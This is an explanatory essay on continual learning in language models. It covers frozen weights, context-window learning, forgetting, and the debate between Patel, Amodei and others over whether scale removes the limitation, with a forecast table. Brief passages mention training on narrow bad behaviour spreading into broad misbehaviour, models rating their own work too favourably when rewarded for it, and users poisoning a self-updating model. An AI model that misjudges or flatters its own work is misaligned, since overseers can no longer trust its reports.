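# Continual learning as a bottleneck for AI systems, and whether scale removes it

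## How models learn, and what stops when they are released

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from new experience without losing what one learned before. People do this throughout their lives. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn while their developers train them and then mostly stop. After a model is released, the numbers that store what it learned normally stay the same, however much people use it. Some researchers consider this a main obstacle to AI that could take over a person's job. Others expect bigger models with more training to make this limitation unimportant.

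Much of the argument now relies on an example from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compared his human video editors with the language models he had spent over a hundred hours trying to fit into his production work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) His editors noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked, and became very good over time, but the models made no such lasting progress. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model his version, but it lost its grasp of his taste when the session ended. Patel proposed testing whether an AI video editor, after six months on the job, understands his preferences, his channel and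 his audience as well as a human would.

### What training does to the weights

A neural network consists of simple units connected in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training starts with random weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes.

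The basic unit of adjustment is the gradient step. A formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the network's output is. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training example has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. The output is 0, so the squared error, used here as the loss, is 4. The derivative for each weight is −4, so with η = 0.1 each weight rises by 0.4. The output is now 0.8 and the loss 1.44. More steps on the same example move both weights towards 1, where the output is right. A large model does the same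 thing with billions of weights and many examples at a time. The network stores no separate copy of the example, only a small change to weights that it also uses for everything else, and most of the difficulty with continual learning comes from this.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies such steps to a huge body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It gives the model broad knowledge drawn from what people have written.

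In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and gradient steps make the better-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the check may be whether the code passes its tests. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that his company collects varied RL tasks so that the model will generalise to tasks it was not trained on. He compared this with early pretraining, when models began to generalise only after developers replaced narrow collections of text with text from across the internet.

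### Why the weights stay fixed afterwards

When someone uses a released model, the computer runs the input through the weights and produces an output. It takes no gradient steps. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, the praise changes none of its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. (Transformer is a publication about AI; the usual design of language model has the same name.)

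Cost is one reason for this arrangement. A single set of weights can serve every customer, whereas a model that learned each customer's preferences in its weights would need a separate set, or at least a separate add-on, for each of them. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the expense and technical difficulty of frequent or per-user updates among the practical limits on combining current methods. The risk of abuse is another reason. Transformer notes that if all feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training.

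Developers also test a model before they release it, but the results apply only as long as the deployed product doesn't change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, makes this its main criticism of current testing. Small updates can have odd side effects. In one case the paper mentions, developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and the model began to bring up goblins more often. In others, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produced much broader bad behaviour. These side effects came from ordinary training runs, which developers could inspect before release, but they would not have that chance if a model updated itself during use.

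Developers keep issuing new versions of their models with updated weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, as a common way to keep it current without repeating pretraining. Transformer therefore overstates the case when it writes that an update means training again on everything the model already learned plus the new material. The difference is small for Patel's purposes, because either way the developer decides what goes in, and a correction he makes one day is not in the weights the next.

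### Learning inside the context window

A model can still change its behaviour within a session, because its output depends on the text it is given as well as on its weights. The context window is how much text and other input the model can take into account at once, counted in tokens. In-context learning is improvement that comes from the contents of this window, with no change to the weights. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a rough line to data it had never seen. Patel's essay is a richer example. His rewritten paragraph entered the window, and the model's next suggestion took account of it.

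Some context windows now hold a million tokens or more, which Amodei put at days or weeks of human reading. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". Long sessions still fill the window, and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its context, may then replace the earlier conversation with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid improvements he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

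### Three places to keep new experience

For most of its history, research on continual learning concerned only the weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the classical statement of the problem in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Tasks T₁, T₂, … arrive in order, each with its own data. When the learner reaches task k, it can no longer freely use the data from earlier tasks, yet it should keep the total expected loss over all k tasks low. They observe that this formulation assumes learning happens through gradient steps in a training stage before deployment, with the result stored in the weights. The goal itself requires none of these assumptions. On-the-job learning, the kind Patel wants, is continual learning from the work a deployed system does and the feedback it gets there, and a system can pass his six-month test wherever it stores what it learns.

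Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the possibilities by where the change is stored. They give a system an internal state z, which includes its stored text as well as its weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution that depends on z and x. If z never changes, the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. Continual learning at any level means experience alters z.

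At their first level, CL1, the system keeps what it learns in its context. It accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session closes. An AI video editor of this kind would need to hold six months of corrections in its context window at once.

CL2 adds an external store, which the system can write to in one session and read from in another. This may be a file of notes, a database of past conversations or a set of written procedures. The editor might record that Patel cut a certain kind of digression, and the harness would load that note the next time. People can read such notes, correct them and delete them. But the system has to find the right one and fit it into the window, and a note holds only what somebody, or some model, managed to put into words. Patel doubts that text summaries can hold much of the tacit part of a job outside software.

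With CL3, the weights change in response to what happens after deployment (Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to the system's architecture). The model would then follow the editor's preferences without needing a note in its context. CL3 is still mostly a subject of research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one recent attempt, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training, and improved on maths problems by up to 6.6 percentage points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

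A system can use several of these places together and move material between them. For example, a developer might train a model to give the same answers without its notes as it gives with them. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or its own outputs when it has extra information. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases and one-off fine-tuning out of their scheme because the system does not make those changes continuously or by itself. They also call a system "frozen" only if it has no means of adapting. Many other writers call a model frozen when its weights stay the same during use, and such a model can be part of a system that keeps extensive notes.

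### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. After its first example, the two-weight network has weights (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained only on a second example, with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Because x₂ is 0, only w₁ changes, rising to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for the old one, where the correct answer is still 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both, but training did not reach them because the error on the old example was no longer being measured. Mixing the old example in with the new one would have led to the right weights. This is the idea behind replay, one of the oldest remedies, which requires the developer to store old data, or a substitute for it, and keep paying to train on it.

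Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing the model on every task after every stage of training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a standard score called backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after the model trained on each one to the end of the whole sequence. A task whose accuracy fell from 80% to 50% would contribute −30 points. A perfect score on old material is not always desirable, because when a fact changes, a good learner should drop the old answer and keep the rest of its knowledge. The same paper calls failure to do so "catastrophic memorizing".

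Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material after long training. Infinite Faculty describes it as old learning interfering with new, whereas in forgetting, new learning interferes with old. A network could lose plasticity even if it forgot nothing.

Reducing either problem tends to worsen the other, which researchers call the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Large, unrestricted changes to the weights let a network learn new material quickly but risk erasing the old. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks protects the old material but slows new learning. A released model with fixed weights is the extreme case of stability, since its weights keep what they have stored but can't take in anything new.

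### Sample efficiency is a different matter

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. Writers often discuss it together with continual learning because humans are good at both, but a system could have either without the other. A chatbot that picks up an unusual format from three examples and loses it when the session ends is sample-efficient, at least for that task, but does not learn continually. Social media feeds are closer to the reverse. Transformer cites them as a loose existing example of AI that keeps learning from its users, and such a system could keep adapting for years even if it needed enormous numbers of clicks.

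Amodei concedes that models are less sample-efficient than humans, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words. He suggests that pretraining falls between human learning and human evolution, since a network starts from random weights and a baby's brain does not start blank. Whether or not he is right, this comparison concerns how much data it takes to build the model. Patel's editor has to learn from a few hundred remarks by one employer, so it needs reasonable sample efficiency on the job as well as somewhere to store what it learns.

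### Three questions that the dispute runs together

People who say that scaling (increasing model size, data and training compute while keeping the same basic method) will solve the problem of continual learning may expect broader training to make it unnecessary, longer contexts to provide it, or larger networks to absorb new training with less damage to what they have already learned. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

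Whether an AI system needs to learn on the job depends on the goal. Infinite Faculty considers continual learning very important but grants that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular aim. A language model may learn a new field of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still produce new results in it. Patel's video editor is a harder case for this view, because a particular employer's tastes may not appear in any training set. If wide prior knowledge is enough for a job, experiments on forgetting are irrelevant to that job.

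When Patel put the six-month test to him, Amodei replied that a capable enough model would look through the earlier interviews and edit history, read what viewers were saying, and question Patel and his staff. The model would receive all of this through its context. Patel answered that programming suits this approach unusually well because the code is a written memory of the project, and that he did not know how many other jobs have anything similar. Whether a system with frozen weights can learn on the job therefore depends on how much of what a worker learns can be recorded, and on how well models use long records.

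To find out whether scaling makes the weights easier to update, researchers have to train networks of different sizes on a sequence of material and measure what they lose. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, reports that larger models lost plasticity later than smaller ones but still lost it. Easier updates would help a developer who wanted to train a deployed model on its own work, but the developer would still need to know whether the job requires that training, or whether a file of notes would work as well for less money.

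## What each side claims and predicts

Patel's June 2025 essay drew replies from several people who build or study language models, and he has revised his argument twice since. Dario Amodei gave the fullest reply, in February 2026. Both think current models fall short of AGI and expect AI that can learn a job. They disagree about whether more of the current kind of training, with longer contexts, will produce such AI, and therefore about when it will arrive.

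### Teaching by written instructions

In the 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel complained that he had no way to give a model high-level feedback. He could keep rewriting its instructions, but this never produced the improvement he saw in employees. He compared the process to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Here, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes get. A model is in the same position as each new student because it starts every session from the same weights.

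The analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words. Some of what Patel wanted his models to learn was easier, since an employer can write down many of his preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that memory features or LoRAs could handle this kind of learning, though not more radical changes. (A LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply posted under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve the podcast tasks, and that developers just hadn't made this easy to use.

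Patel answered part of this by noting that his editors had become good without anybody building a practice environment for each piece of their work. He could imagine a model that turned a general remark into practice problems and trained on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build and might not work for many kinds of feedback.

Greenblatt thinks human learning works much like RL. A worker sees from a colleague's comment, or from the result itself, that something went well or badly, and changes a good deal after that one case. A model could do this too, but less well, because models judge their own work poorly once training rewards them for a favourable judgment, and because they learn less from each case. Greenblatt calls these differences of degree and says that both are shrinking. He may be right, but he cites no measurements of either, and even differences of degree can take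 many years to close.

Greenblatt also objected that a lack of on-the-job learning was not what held AI back at most useful tasks. In June 2025, models could not match a programmer given three hours for a job. Six months of familiarity with an employer hardly matters for a job that short, and Greenblatt attributed the failures to models being bad agents or getting confused. That observation is now old, and the argument gets weaker as models manage longer tasks. But he shared much of Patel's outlook. His median date for AI causing drastic change was roughly 2032, and he doubted that AI would automate office work on a massive scale without further progress.

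Greenblatt also questioned whether Patel's test, that a system learn a job as quickly as a person does, was too demanding. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, for the same amount of computation, would become vastly superhuman almost at once on existing hardware. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research while it still learns less efficiently than a person, by using far more data and computation. On this view, a system might do much of people's work before it could pass Patel's test.

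### Skills trained in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of firms that build RL environments for AI companies, which use them to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this "pre-baking" is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a human assistant can learn to read one laboratory's slides and then learn that laboratory's next small task, whereas building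 a separate training pipeline for each isn't worthwhile.

Patel's inference from the companies' spending is harder to accept. A company may train a skill once because that is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer, and Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers. Amodei's aim of getting models to generalise by training them on varied tasks would also justify the expense. Neither explanation resolves the biologist's problem, because the biologist's slides are not in any model's training data.

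Patel also doubted that companies could automate AI research first and leave the automated researchers to discover how to learn. He thought it implausible that systems without a child's basic learning ability would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. One commenter replied that such systems would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the remaining work would take people 5 to 15 years, the commenter argued, AI that does the programming and helps interpret experiments might cut that to 1 to 3 years. This reply assumes that programming and experiments account for most of the delay, and that nobody has to wait for a new idea.

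In the December essay, Patel predicted that continual learning would progress gradually, as in-context learning has. GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning impressively in 2020, and developers are still improving it. Patel thought a lab would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level ability might take another 5 to 10 years. He did not expect the first lab to pull far ahead, because rivals would copy the feature and because the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had not.

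### Amodei's alternative

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei first answers Patel by pointing to generalisation from broad training. This differs from learning over one lifetime, but the model keeps the skills it gains. He says a pretrained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and that this breadth might by itself make models better than people at everything.

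Amodei argued that in-context learning supplies some of what training leaves out, since a million tokens can hold days of human learning. In programming, for example, a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that the model's lack of a year at the company is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Patel objected that few jobs have a written record like a codebase. Amodei replied that Patel had conceded his point, because in programming, at least, the context window had supplied everything that a human had to learn on the job.

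Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was not sure, and said there might be gaps, but he expected the two to get AI a large part of the way. He added that Anthropic was also working on a single model that learns on the job, and that there was "a good chance" of solving this in the next year or two. Transformer reports that he had said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, if the techniques in recent research scale.

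Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more confident than Amodei. He called continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people. Transformer quotes him as writing that if developers keep scaling, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". A reader pointed out in a comment at Interconnects that Patel means adjustments to the weights, while Lambert's "memory" is closer to in-context learning, so part of their disagreement is about definitions. But Lambert's claim that the result will be "indistinguishable" is about behaviour, so Patel's video editor would test it whatever the mechanism.

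In October 2025, Patel suggested to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that continual learning might emerge from RL without being programmed in, as in-context learning did from pretraining. If each RL task covered many sessions, a model might discover how to keep useful notes or fine-tune itself, because remembering would earn reward. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said he didn't fully agree, since a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same place. That is true of current models, but under the proposal a model could store what it learns in its notes or weights. The cost of training on tasks that last for many sessions may be a bigger difficulty.

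Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, disputes the first step of Amodei's argument. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who also does well after only 100 hours. Sutskever suspects that companies choose RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes at work. He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

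Sutskever calls models' poor generalisation "super obvious" and supports this with analogies rather than measurements. Amodei relies partly on the precedent of early pretraining. The two views are compatible up to a point, because more varied training can improve generalisation and still leave it far below a person's. In that case, Amodei's view holds only if the training is varied enough to make up the difference.

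### Work that happens only once

Patel took up that problem in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He began with a fair summary of the other side. On this view, training is inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Learning within a session is what matters to users, and it has been improving. Optimists expect scale to remove this obstacle as it removed earlier ones in language processing.

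Patel objects that RL requires more than a way to check the answer. The task must also have what he calls grindability, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Programming has this, because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a software project with a feature missing, and test what each one writes. Computer use is harder to practise this way. Amazon, for example, will not let a thousand agents practise on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, but so far this takes a lot of labour, and Patel thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than programming. His other reasons are poorer pretraining data and the space that video takes up in the context window.

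Repetition matters because the reward carries little information. In the simplest form of RL, the model makes hundreds or thousands of choices and receives one score at the end, which training applies to all of them. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". Training therefore also reinforces the mistakes made in a successful attempt. Over many attempts, these mistakes average out.

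A rough calculation shows how many attempts this can take. Suppose that opening a sales call with a question raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 55%. With n calls of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about √(0.5/n). At n = 800 it is 2.5 percentage points, half the size of the effect, which is about when the effect becomes distinguishable from luck. A simulator could supply those 1,600 calls quickly, but someone building a company gets one attempt, which lasts for years, and can't go back to change a single decision and see what would have happened. Patel's other examples are winning court cases and becoming as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. He argues that learning such things from experience requires much better sample efficiency than RL now gives.

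Sutskever expects developers to get more out of each attempt by making more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. But he says that anything possible with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly, so he does not think value functions are what is missing.

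Another answer is to pool experience across many copies of an AI system. A commenter on Patel's December essay imagined tens of thousands of copies working across the economy, with the system itself deciding which skills to train next. Together, the copies might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn new jobs faster. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. This seems right, and it narrows Patel's argument. Businesses make millions of sales calls, so an AI company could collect plenty of real attempts without a simulator. Pooling helps much less with rare tasks or with practices specific to one laboratory.

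The labs are betting that a model trained on repeatable tasks will become a general agent that can learn unrepeatable ones within a session. Patel calls this an open empirical question. We can use grindability to identify skills that developers can't easily train directly, but not to determine whether models will acquire those skills from training on other things. Amodei and Sutskever disagree on this same question about generalisation.

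### Amodei's remark about long contexts

During their interview, Patel told Amodei that models get worse when the context becomes very long. Amodei replied that this may happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel later took this as Amodei inadvertently admitting that training on short tasks doesn't generalise to long tasks. If so, Patel asked, how could training on office tasks generalise to building a business? He added that he might be reading too much into the reply.

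Amodei was probably talking about the length of a context, which is different from the length of a task. A model might handle very long inputs badly because it never met them in training, yet still use notes to apply what it learned from one-hour projects to a project of several weeks. Amodei also qualified his explanation with a "maybe" and proposed training at longer contexts as a remedy. He regards this, and the storage needed to serve longer contexts, as engineering problems.

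This remedy creates a difficulty for Amodei. He estimates that a million tokens hold between two days and two weeks of human learning, so six months would take 13 million to 91 million tokens. In the interview, Patel guessed 10 to 100 million. If models must train on contexts as long as the ones they will work with, developers need training material of that length. Patel pointed out that longer contexts mean fewer samples for the same amount of computation. A budget of a trillion tokens provides a million sequences of a million tokens, but only ten thousand of 100 million. Realistic records of six months' work would also be hard to produce in bulk, which brings back the problem of grindability.

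Sufficiently long context windows may be within reach. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. Patel understated this progress when he said that windows grew from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth at 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows would go from one million to 100 million tokens in about 16 months. A window of that size could hold six months of records, but the model would still have to use them well.

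### Whether the learning has to return to the weights

Patel argues in a June 2026 essay that even excellent learning within a session is not enough, because the session ends. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users, and says this does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet a model could learn during deployment how organisations really operate and what mistakes it tends to make. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and gets ever more classroom case studies instead.

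The waste is a good reason to train on experience from deployment, but a weaker reason to have a model update itself as it works. Patel's December essay reports the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Similarly, in the forecasting scenario AI 2027, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and later every day. Both schemes put what was learned into the weights and could use fairly ordinary training to do it.

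Patel's other reason is storage. To avoid repeating calculations, a language model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, in the KV cache. In the Karpathy interview, Patel said this takes 320 kilobytes per token for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights, which take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A hundred million tokens would take 32 terabytes for one user. These figures show why Patel says a cache can't simply keep growing, though they aren't a forecast, since newer designs can hold longer contexts.

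Pretraining, by contrast, leaves only about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token the model reads. Patel thinks this compression helps a learner generalise, and notes that people also compress what they learn. Karpathy similarly says that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that some process distils it into the brain during sleep. Language models have no such phase. He imagines one in which a model would review what had happened, generate practice data from it and train a small set of weights for each user, perhaps a LoRA.

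Karpathy's account also gives a reason to keep some information out of the weights. He calls what a model remembers from training a "hazy recollection", whereas the model can directly access text in its context window. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context. An assistant that must remember a client's exact instructions may likewise do better reading them from a file than relying on its weights.

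Patel is right that a system can't keep every token forever, but notes are also a form of compression, and a few pages of them take up almost no space. He rejects notes because he thinks text loses the tacit part of experience, so his case for storing what a system learns in its weights still depends on the saxophone analogy.

### Revenue and the replacement of workers

Patel told Amodei he doubted that AI would change the world hugely if it could not learn on the fly. Amodei answered that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue. This does not answer the claim that a system must learn on the job to replace a worker. Patel puts the world's wage bill at upwards of $50 trillion a year. Revenue of $2 trillion would be 4% of that, and AI companies could earn it by selling systems that do parts of many jobs while people keep those jobs. Amodei makes a similar distinction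 in programming, where he says a model could write 90% of the code without demand for engineers falling by anything close to 90%.

The revenue claim does conflict with a prediction Patel made in December. He predicted that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that reaching trillions would require further abilities. Amodei thinks trillions are possible without continual learning. The labs' revenue will eventually show who was closer, even if it reveals little about particular jobs.

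Patel also predicted in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who thought that even then companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the data was easy enough to collect. Progress has not stopped, so nobody can check either prediction.

Amodei did give a forecast on the narrower question of when an AI editor would pass Patel's six-month test. Asked by Patel, he guessed one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. He made this conditional on models becoming reliable at using a computer. His forecast directly addresses the claim about workers, but it rests on his general expectations for AI. He pointed to no job outside programming where a model had already learned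 this way.

### The forecasts

Most of the dated forecasts run well past 2026. The table shows where they stood in early October of that year.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas and Bricken, reported by Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Reliable computer-use agents that can, for example, do a user's taxes | End of 2026 | Not yet due; Patel still called progress slow in June 2026 |
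| Douglas, reported by Transformer, January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Not yet due; Patel still treated it as a future breakthrough in June 2026 |
| Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | A lab releases something it calls continual learning | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "A good chance" that continual learning is solved | February 2027 to February 2028 | Open |
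| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | AI editor as good as a human after six months, about even odds | 2027 to 2029 | Open |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, even odds | 2028 | Open |
| Co-author of AI 2027, comment at Dwarkesh Podcast | AI learns on the job as a human does, 50% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | The same, for any white-collar work, even odds | 2032 | Open |
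| Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | Human-level continual learning | About 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Karpathy to Patel, October 2025 | Agents that work like employees, with continual learning among the problems to solve | About 2035 | Open |
| Sutskever, reported by *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* | A learner like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" | About 2030 to 2045 | Open |

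The forecasters are not all predicting the same thing. Karpathy's ten-year forecast covers several problems besides continual learning, and he calls it an intuition from about 15 years in the field. Transformer also reports that he said continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away. A co-author of AI 2027 attributed the four-year gap between his date and Patel's to the help he expects from AI. He thinks that once models are superhuman programmers, research that would have lasted until 2032 will finish within the year.

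Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast. At the end of 2025, models could still adapt only within the context window, according to a person interviewed by Snorkel AI, a data company. The forecast will also be among the hardest to judge, because a lab could release a limited product before January and call the problem solved. Douglas might then consider the forecast met, while Patel could fairly say that this was the "broken early version" he had predicted would come first. Finding out which of them was right would require using the product in a job for six months.

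## Earlier supposed barriers and what removed them

People who expect scaling to solve continual learning often cite past cases. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 sums up their argument: the supposedly fundamental problems of language processing "collapsed against the flood of compute", so the lack of continual learning may collapse too. There is some evidence for this. Researchers once doubted that neural networks could work out what a pronoun refers to, or combine familiar words in new ways, and language models now do both. But in most of the well-documented cases, people did more than build a larger model.

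### From fiction to the web

Amodei's own example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, where he then worked. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of fiction, and that getting better at predicting fiction barely improved its predictions of other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalise. OpenAI released the two models in 2018 and 2019, so the problem lasted about a year.

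GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many weights as GPT-1, so the example can't show whether size or variety was responsible. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separates the amount of data from its variety in image models, by varying how much data a model saw, how many concepts the data contained, and how many combinations of those concepts appeared. The models learned to handle new combinations when the data was more varied, and more data alone was not enough. If the same is true of text, training on far more fiction would not have produced GPT-2.

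Amodei's GPT-1 example is good evidence that broad data improves generalisation, which he expects to happen again with RL. It is weaker evidence that scale removes barriers that experts thought it couldn't remove, because he named nobody who had considered GPT-1's narrowness a fundamental limit.

### Pronouns and common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he considered better than the Turing test, because it would be easy to mark and hard to game. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used an example in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. Replace "large" with "small" and "it" means the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get half of these sentences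 right. Levesque thought doing much better would take some understanding of the world.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to beat the test. At the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. On a standard set of 273 sentences, the best score then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, eight years after Levesque proposed the test.

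The successful systems were transformers pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on similar pronoun puzzles. The transformer dates from 2017, so nobody could have solved the puzzles in 2011 by enlarging the networks of the day. But pretraining a transformer soon became the standard way to build a language model, so it isn't unreasonable to count this case as a success for scale.

Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had developed the challenge with Levesque, and they no longer think it tested what they wanted. Simple word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can get the answer from word statistics. When other researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for such flaws, the models' results dropped significantly. The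 cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the contest would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without advancing understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. Their list of common-sense failures dates from 2022 and is weak evidence about today's models, but at least in 2019, machines passed the test without the ability it was meant to measure.

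### New combinations of familiar words

A person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability, known as compositional generalisation. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test of it called SCAN. The test has 20,910 commands in a language of 13 words, and a network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump.

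When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. They then trained networks only on commands that take up to 22 actions, and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network translated 20.8% of these correctly, although its training data included every word and every part of the longer commands. Some of its errors came from giving answers of the wrong length, but when the researchers supplied the right length, its score rose only to 60.2%.

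People soon questioned SCAN, as they had the Winograd schemas. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argued that success on SCAN would not necessarily show strong generalisation.

 

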